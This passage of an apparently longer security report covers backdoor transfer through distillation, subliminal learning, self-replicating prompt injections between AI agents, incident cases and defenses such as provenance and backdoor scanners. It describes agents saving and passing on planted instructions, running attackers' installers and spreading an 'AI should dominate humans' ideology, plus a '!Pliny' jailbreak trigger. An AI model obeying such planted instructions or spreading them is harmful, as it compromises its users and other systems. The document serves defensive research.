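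A backdoor can pass down the chain only if the training material shows how the teacher responds to the trigger. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that almost always refused a request containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, sometimes inherited much more. Text contains only the tokens the teacher produced, while logits also include its scores for the alternatives.

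Distillation does not reliably remove a backdoor, because an attacker can design one to survive it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors of this kind.

One model can pass general traits to another through unrelated text, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in two small open models.

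The 2026 experiments found the effect in many other kinds of data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference passed on even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tested. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may also pick up a related trait, so testing only for the teacher's own trait could miss a change.

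In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used student models trained on number sequences to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than when the original model interpreted the prompts, but preferences for a colour or style didn't carry over.

Filters that scan the training text can't catch a trait that isn't expressed in any sentence. Examining the student may work better. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that identified the trait of nearly every student from its parameters, including traits that never appeared in the images. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest checking the data through its *gradients*, the adjustments that training on it would make to a model's parameters. In their tests, the gradients reflected the teacher's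 trait when the researchers had created it by altering the teacher's internal activity.

Subliminal learning could let an intruder corrupt a dataset without editing it. Someone who changed a teacher model's system prompt while it was generating training data, then changed it back, might leave behind a biased dataset that looks clean. This is an inference from the experiments, and nobody is known to have done it.

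It is also unclear how much harm an attacker could do this way. These tests mostly used harmless preferences, although Gisler and colleagues cite earlier work in which misaligned behaviour also spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The eight-task experiment also used LoRA, so it doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the LoRA explanation hard to check for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

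In the eight-task experiment, the teacher and student also started as the same model. The risk is therefore clearest when a company trains a model on text generated by an earlier version of that model.

### Instructions that copy themselves between agents

Agents can pass on a malicious instruction without being trained on it. If they share a memory or a retrieval store, a planted entry can reach all of them for as long as it stays there. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites MINJA, an attack that planted entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

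If each agent has its own memory, the instruction has to make each agent copy it. The agent must save the instruction somewhere it will read again and later send it to the next agent in a form that still works there. Package worms spread similarly, but they copy code and rely on stolen credentials.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. Morris II spread through email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages. Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between models. Experiments from 2026 are closer to real use. *AgentWorm* spread instructions between agents running on OpenClaw, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* spread them between different agent programs through saved files.

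OpenAI found self-copying instructions while attacking its own models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes an email with hidden text that instructed an assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply carried the instruction to the next reader. GPT-5.4-mini was vulnerable to this attack and to one that copied itself into a file, while GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to one that spread through Slack messages. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

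*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured how ideas spread in teams of six coding agents. One agent had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted the ideology as having spread to another agent if that agent's memory file clearly advocated it at the end. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread more easily. When the first agent could message only one other, the ideology rarely spread any further.

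A second experiment paired agents for short conversations, after which they kept only their files. Here the researchers also tested instructions to take an action, such as running an unknown installer. The first agent infected its partner 61% of the time. Later agents infected their partners 55% of the time if they had copied the instructions into the file that guides their behaviour in every session, and 17% of the time if they had saved them elsewhere. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune.

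The same methods failed on a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware. The message persuaded an agent to run an installer, which overwrote the agent's guiding file with a fresh copy of the instructions. This is a clear case of amplification, because the message alone didn't spread and the installer relied on the message to get agents to run it.

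### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants that never contact each other. Each simulated user had an assistant with a private memory, and the users exchanged ordinary files. The attacker planted instructions in one file. An assistant that read the file saved the instructions to its memory and wrote them into files it created later. It also sent each new file to a service run by the attacker, which returned it with an intact copy of the instructions.

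The researchers simulated 36 settings, such as software teams and households, with 3 to 12 assistants in each. They also simulated three larger ones with 30 assistants and three planted files. A *hop* is one step in the chain, starting with the first assistant to pick up the instructions.

| Model | Assistants that kept the attacker's goal (3–12 per group) | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Assistants infected in groups of 30 |
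|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

The larger groups had more planted files and ran for up to 60 time steps instead of 10 to 20, which probably explains part of the wider spread.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a group ran the same model, nothing screened what the assistants saved to memory, and the assistants could send files to an unknown outside service. The researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop.

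Real groups of agents often run different models, so an instruction has to work on more than one model to spread widely. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their action instructions mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of them also worked on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the instructions from its own file and warned the other agent. Transfer between models therefore happens but is inconsistent, as it was between versions of Magika.

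### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether an infection grows depends on the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infected system causes:

R = contacts per system × chance of passing the infection on at each contact

New infections tend to increase each round if R is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. If each infected system contacts five others and has a 30% chance of infecting each one, R is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5. Starting from one infected system, the tenth round produces about 58 new infections on average, bringing the total to about 171 infected systems. If the chance is 10%, R is 0.5, and the first system leads to an average of one more infection across all rounds.

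An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few infected systems may happen not to pass the infection on. Let q be the chance that an infection starting from one system eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the five contacts must either escape infection (0.7) or become infected and start a branch that dies out (0.3 × q). So

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^5

which gives a q of about 0.32. Even at a 30% chance of transmission, roughly a third of these infections would fizzle out.

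In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which tested groups of 30 assistants, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The formula does not include this decline because it places no limit on the supply of new contacts.

### Where real networks differ

Contacts are also spread much less evenly among assistants than the formula assumes. In those larger groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its group. An attacker would therefore spread an infection much further by starting with a widely read author than with an average one, and a stolen password could let the attacker choose where to start.

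Files also keep spreading an infection after the assistant that wrote them has stopped. One file in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and the chains it started accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected file again the next day.

The message can change as it spreads. In some of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, agents kept passing a message on just as often while its original ideology faded. In one chain, a claim about American dominance turned into a remark about the computers the agents ran on. An attacker who wants a specific action therefore needs accurate copying as well as an R above 1. The texts that lasted longest included instructions to copy them word for word.

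When a group contains several types of agent, the calculation needs more than one average. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to cover how often each type infects every other type and how quickly people reset or isolate infected agents. In an invented example, each infected email assistant infects two coding agents on average, and each infected coding agent infects 0.8 email assistants. The infection grows even though 0.8 is below 1, because every two steps multiply the number of infections by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6.

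The paper also warns that common model versions and shared prompts can make failures cluster. Suppose a third of companies run a model that passes on an instruction 30% of the time, and the rest run one that never does. The average chance is 10%, so with five contacts the formula gives an R of 0.5, which predicts that the infection will die out. But inside a company where every agent runs the vulnerable model, R is 1.5, so the infection can spread.

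### Whether relying on a few suppliers makes this worse

If most companies buy their models from the same few suppliers, one flaw can affect many of them at once. The usual counterargument is that large suppliers have the resources to find and repair flaws that small ones would miss.

There is some evidence that large suppliers can protect their models in ways that small ones can't. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that could break nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. OpenAI also plans to train future models to resist self-copying instructions. Few small suppliers could afford to do the same.

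However, a model that resists GPT-Red's attacks can still be vulnerable to other attackers. GPT-5.6 Luna was the hardest of the four models to infect in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but the researchers still found instructions that reached 60% to 80% of assistants in the larger groups. The extra training seems to have made the attack harder without preventing it.

Both sides can be right, because sharing a supplier can lower the average number of companies affected while raising the chance that all are affected together. Suppose ten companies each face a 10% chance that their supplier's model is corrupted in a given year. With ten unrelated suppliers, one company is affected on average, and the chance that all ten are affected is one in ten billion. With a single supplier, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten are affected is 10%. If the single supplier's better security halves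 the risk, the average falls to 0.5, but the chance that all ten are affected is still 5%.

A company choosing a supplier should therefore usually prefer the more secure one, even if many other companies use it. A regulator responsible for a country's hospitals has more reason to worry about them sharing a supplier, because patients can go elsewhere if one hospital has to shut down its systems, but not if they all do.

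How quickly a supplier can repair the damage depends on where the corruption has spread. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model for every customer at once. But the supplier can't recall checkpoints that people have downloaded, retrain models that other companies have distilled from the corrupted one, or delete instructions that agents have saved in customers' files.

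## How often attackers combine the two methods in practice

If phishing counts, attackers combine the two methods every day. In early 2026, for example, attackers running an ordinary phishing campaign put invisible characters, a form of adversarial input, into millions of emails to get them past a filter. Public records contain far fewer cases in which someone broke into an organisation's systems and also manipulated a model.

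### What incident databases can count

Public databases of AI incidents were not designed to separate out attacks that combine the two methods. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It accepts any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, so most entries are unrelated to hacking. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents drawn from news reports, 9.09% of incidents concern security flaws in AI systems or attacks on them, and 18.16% fall into a category that includes the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons.

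Poisoning is especially hard to count. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the OWASP ranking of security risks with 6,639 incident records. About 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which mostly list known flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate from these records how often data and model poisoning occurs, so they based its rank entirely on a survey of about 29 practitioners.

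### Three groups of cases

Individual cases are more informative than totals. The table includes only cases where somebody acted against real systems or the public web, and where the victim, an authority or an outside investigator described what happened. It groups them by what the attackers are known to have done, not by what their access would have allowed. The cases are examples, so the number in each group doesn't show how common that group is.

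| Case | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-in, no known change to a model** | | |
| Mercor, March 2026 | An intruder copied data after the LiteLLM compromise | Strong on the theft, from the victim's notice |
| Microsoft repositories, June 2026 | The Miasma worm spread malware that steals credentials | Strong on the malware, weaker on how the attackers got in |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Intruders stole secrets, billing data and AI datasets | Strong on the theft, from the victim's account |
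| **Manipulation without a break-in** | | |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Someone uploaded many altered ransomware samples, which scanners labelled as the real thing | Moderate, from one security company's analysis |
| Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Two people fooled a face check with manipulated video | Strong, from a criminal case |
| Pravda network | About 150 Russian propaganda sites published articles suited to AI crawlers | Strong on publication, weak on any effect on training |
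| **Both methods** | | |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An intruder put instructions for an AI agent into an official coding extension | Strong, from Amazon's own account |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious packages told victims' AI tools to search for secrets | Strong, from the packages themselves |
| Cline, February 2026 | Someone published an unauthorised package, possibly after a prompt injection | Strong on the package, moderate on the injection |

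The VirusTotal and tax-system cases come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which labels its case studies as either incidents or exercises. One of the exercises clearly combines the two methods. Microsoft's security testers used a valid account to steal data from an internal Azure service, then used that data to develop adversarial inputs against the service. This shows that the combination can work, but not that criminals use it.

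The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) cites a similar case from a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. An attacker bypassed the login on an agent application, obtained a key and used $600,000 worth of model time in three weeks without altering anything.

In the second group, people try to influence models through public data, but the results are uncertain. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found no good evidence that the Pravda articles had changed a model through training. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost exclusively on narrow topics with few reliable sources, which suggests that they found the articles through web search. This group also includes the website owners who use poisoning tools against crawlers.

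Banerjee also describes a backdoor that apparently nobody intended. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many *jailbreaks*, prompts that remove a model's restrictions, on the social network X that Grok 4 learned to associate the name with jailbreaks. Typing "!Pliny" then removed the model's restrictions. This wasn't an attack, but it suggests that public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model.

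The cases in the third group differ in how much the combination helped the attackers. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker planted instructions for the agent to delete files and cloud resources, but Amazon said a syntax error kept them from running. Even without the error, the attacker would have gained little, because someone who can change an extension's code can usually make it delete files directly. The Nx attackers gained somewhat more, because an AI tool can search an unfamiliar computer without a fixed list of places to look, though ordinary malware can also search for secrets.

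Cline is the best candidate for real amplification, but it also has the weakest evidence that both methods were involved. The AI Incident Database describes the attacker only as having "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

In all three cases, the attackers manipulated what a model read while it was in use. None is known to have altered training data or a model's parameters.

### The sabotage at ByteDance

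In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

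ByteDance's statement is good evidence that sabotage took place, since the company had no obvious reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence of the scale of the damage, which the company had an interest in playing down. Unconfirmed accounts described malicious code in shared model files, which is also the danger with pickle checkpoints.

The case doesn't belong in the third group because an intern already has an account and doesn't have to break in. But an outsider who stole that account's password might have been able to do the same damage. The case supports the claim that ordinary access is enough to disrupt training, but it doesn't show that outside hackers have used such access to do so. It also involved disruption, which people tend to notice, rather than a hidden backdoor.

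In May 2025, the AI company xAI reported that someone had changed the instructions in the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. This change also seems to have come from inside the company. Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations, and users noticed quickly because the answers were so strange.

### The sceptical case

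Sceptics argue that real attackers rarely need the methods most common in the research literature, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument most fully. In evasion research, a *gradient* measures how much a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's output. Attackers can use it to find an effective change efficiently, but computing it usually requires access to the model or a good copy.

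"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The paper also examined data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to review. Most were unlike anything in its training data. A close examination of 100 of the evasive pages found decades-old tricks.

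Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that attackers have to defeat a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale probing, and the system delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily test thousands of variations.

Their final argument concerns the money and effort an attack takes, since a real attacker will choose the working method that requires the least. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and did not use gradients. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of how long the work took. The researchers reviewed 88 papers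 on attacks and defences in machine learning and found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

The phishing data contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, a limitation that favours the sceptics. A page optimised with gradients could have made the detector confident that it was harmless, in which case experts would never have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers.

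*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that gradient-based attacks are less practical than simple blind changes to network traffic when the target is a model that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally see such a model's parameters or send it queries.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They compared the access that outsiders actually have with the access that researchers assume for six common types of attack. All six were possible in practice, but the research often assumed more access than attackers have. Poisoning studies assumed that attackers could change an unrealistically large share of the training data, and evasion studies assumed that they could make too many queries to the model.

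These answers describe access that companies grant, so they are weak evidence about attackers who break in. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only public access and that the real exposure may be larger. Their finding on poisoning also predates the experiments in which 250 documents were enough to install a simple backdoor.

Prompt injection fits the sceptics' view of attackers. An attacker doesn't need to compute gradients, only to put a persuasive sentence where the model will read it. If attackers choose the easiest method, they should use prompt injection more as companies give AI agents more access. The cases in the third group all involve, or may involve, plain written instructions.

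Recent attacks carried out with AI also tend to exploit old weaknesses. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that it had seen many more attacks by people using AI agents since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw.

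This finding is about attackers' use of AI and doesn't measure attacks on models. But it suggests that attackers mostly use this powerful new tool to find forgotten keys and unprotected systems. They have little reason to learn how to poison a model while those methods work.

### Why tampering could go unreported

The main reply to the sceptics is that successful tampering may never become public. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed operators normal readings while it changed how the machines ran. A backdoor could stay hidden similarly.

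Tampered software is easier to spot than a tampered model or training dataset. According to times in the AI Incident Database, an automated monitor flagged the unauthorised Cline package about 14 minutes after its release. The package contained a new installation script, which anyone could find by comparing the package with the previous version. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't inspect its parameters or training data.

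Some forms of tampering would be easier to find. Banerjee expects testers to notice a consistent political bias, and developers to notice crude changes to a model's parameters if they compare the model with saved checkpoints. But Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not check the records that would reveal an attack.

Underreporting affects ordinary AI incidents too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

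A simple calculation shows how much can be inferred from a lack of cases. Suppose there have been N attacks of some kind, and each has a chance d of being discovered and made public. If the attacks are independent,

P(no public cases) = (1 − d)^N

The value of d is unknown, so the values here are invented. If d is 50%, the chance that five attacks would produce no public cases is only 3%, so a lack of cases would be good evidence that such attacks are rare. If d is 5%, that chance is 60% for ten attacks and still about 8% for 50.

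The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage of widely used models, but weak evidence against a small number of hidden backdoors. It can't be used to estimate how many hidden backdoors exist, because it would look the same whether there were a few or none.

The reply is also stronger when applied to spies than to ordinary criminals. The criminals in the known cases mostly looked for keys and data. A government planning long-term sabotage would have more reason to alter a model and keep the change secret.

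### What a break-in costs

The sceptics' argument depends on costs, and at least one of them is falling fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger protections than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research systems.

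| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run in the test took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At a real AI developer, an intruder who controlled the research systems could reach datasets and checkpoints, though the test didn't include that step.

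These prices don't cover a whole break-in. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a configuration mistake let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats this as starting with a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of the cost of moving through a network than of the cost of getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

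The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. This matters because the NCSC describes current AI-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect. If each attempt cost $168 and had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past defenders, the average cost per success would be $1,680. That would still be cheap, but defenders who stop one attack usually make the next one harder.

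AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections, and used a small network without cloud services or real users. Most companies' networks are larger and messier, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

The $168 covers only the use of the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of getting a capable model without safeguards. Criminals can instead run freely downloadable models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that these trailed leading models on hacking tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent advances.

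On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A week earlier, the NCSC had said that attackers' AI tools gave them no new capability. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described attacks already seen, while the later one was a response to a test of stronger models.

Cheaper break-ins won't necessarily persuade a thief to tamper with models. Once inside, the thief has already paid for the break-in, so the remaining choice depends on

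extra profit = value of altering the model − extra cost and risk of altering it

This formula doesn't include the cost of the break-in, so a thief who sells stolen keys has no more reason to poison a dataset after a $200 break-in than after a $10,000 one. Cheaper break-ins could still increase the number of combined attacks, because more intruders could attempt them.

The price of a break-in matters more to an attacker whose only goal is to change a model. If the change is worth $5,000 to them, a $10,000 break-in makes no sense, but a $200 one might. Poisoning public data can also be cheap, as with the lapsed domains estimated to cost $60, but the attacker can't be sure the data will reach a particular model. A cheap break-in could give them direct access to the dataset they want to change.

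## Defences that verify data and models, and defences that limit damage

As break-ins get easier, more intruders will be able to change a company's data or models. Defenders can check whether a file or model is what it should be, and they can set up their systems to limit the harm an intruder or a misled model can do. The available checks detect swapped files well but are much worse at detecting bad contents.

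### What signatures, provenance and bills of materials prove

A *digital signature* is a code computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. If an attacker changes even one parameter in a signed checkpoint, the check fails. It still passes if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if the attacker stole the secret key and signed the altered file.

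*Build provenance* is a signed record of the build system, source code and settings used to make a piece of software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such records. As SLSA (2026) explains, an impostor can register a package under a confusing name but can't produce a record that names the real project's source code. If the real PyTorch component had come with provenance, users who required a record naming its source code could have rejected the fake one in 2022.

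An *AI bill of materials* lists what went into a system, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions. After the LiteLLM compromise, a company with accurate lists could have looked up which of its products used the library. But a list's accuracy depends on the person or program that wrote it, and the list doesn't show whether a dataset has been poisoned. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise developers to write down and justify their security assumptions about every component they take from others, even when its maker discloses nothing.

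| Record | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the contents are safe, and whether someone stole the key |
| Build provenance | A particular build system made the file from particular source code | Whether the source code was malicious, or an attacker's code was running during the build |
| AI bill of materials | What the maker says the system contains | Whether the list is complete and the components are clean |

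The model file that a developer signs may also differ from the one a company runs. Companies often compress a model by rounding its parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite attacks triggered by this rounding, in which the original model behaves normally but the compressed one doesn't. A company should therefore test and sign the version it runs.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

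TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other packages that its victims maintained.

News reports said the packages carried valid provenance, and the official accounts confirm this. According to TanStack's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker published under the project's legitimate identity. SLSA confirms that the provenance records were cryptographically valid and named the correct repository and release process. Some reports said the records met the standard's Build Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only Level 2.

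The attack resembled the one on Cline but didn't involve an AI agent. TanStack's build system automatically ran code from a change proposed by a stranger, and that code tampered with a cache shared with the release job. When a maintainer later accepted an unrelated change, the release job loaded the tampered files. The attacker's code then took the temporary token that identified the job to npm and published the packages itself. The provenance correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's release job, where the attacker's code was running.

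SLSA Level 2 requires a hosted build service that authenticates its records. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't tamper with another's cache, and code running in a build can't reach the keys that sign its provenance. SLSA's maintainers believe a Level 3 system would have prevented the cache tampering. They are judging their own standard, but the reasoning is sound, because the attacker used the shared cache to get from the proposed change to the release job. Level 3 would not have fixed the setting that let a stranger's code run.

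Customers who checked that each package came from the expected build system would have accepted the malicious ones. A better clue was that new packages appeared even though both release jobs had failed their tests and skipped the official publishing step. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes later. According to TanStack's own account, reposted in traeai's *Postmortem*, the failed tests were lucky, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

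Three weeks later, an attacker exploited a different weakness at Red Hat. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports that 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages all carried valid provenance. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attacker used a developer's GitHub account, which malware in a code-editor extension had compromised. npm trusted a release file with a particular name on any branch (parallel version of the code) in Red Hat's repositories, so the attacker created new branches with a malicious version of that file. Red Hat found no products that contained the packages.

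Isolated builds would probably not have stopped this attack, because the build system correctly followed the attacker's instructions. A rule that only reviewed code may be released would have been more useful. SLSA has a separate set of records that show whether a change went through the required review, and customers can refuse software that lacks them.

Customers can also rely on *rebuilders*, independent parties who build the same source code on their own machines. If a rebuilder's result should match the original build but doesn't, someone may have tampered with the original. Rebuilding would have exposed the compromised TanStack packages, though it doesn't necessarily catch malicious code that was already in the source. Models are much harder to check this way, because few developers publish everything needed to repeat a training run, and even a faithful repeat usually ends with slightly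 different parameters. OPEN-1B, which lets outsiders replay single training steps exactly, is a rare exception.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a checkpoint usually can't inspect the data behind it, so it may want to examine the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour, and it works in four steps:

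1. **Make the model recite.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs with different settings. With no question to answer, the model tends to repeat text from its training. The backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups the outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
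3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the ten best candidates.** It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly the same, or at least doubles the share of insecure code.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several questions:

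score = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D

A is the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. H is the *entropy* of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is, with small corrections for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low, because the model processes it separately from the question, its output becomes almost certain, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For example, a model that gives eight next tokens equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one token to 99% and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

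Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that writes a fixed hateful sentence | 41 | 36 | 12% missed |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 | 17% missed |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 | No false alarms |

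The scanner missed some models because the trigger was not among the repeated fragments or was not in the final ten. Its detection rate also varied between models. With the fixed-sentence backdoor, it detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8^13). The false-alarm rate matters because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All of these numbers except the 88% are hypothetical. The scanner would raise about 109 alarms, of which around 100 would be false. Someone would have to examine each alarm, although the suspected trigger would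 give them a place to start.

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the scanner because a partly correct guess can expose them. The trigger for the fixed sentence was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, but in the smallest model a single vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words set off backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

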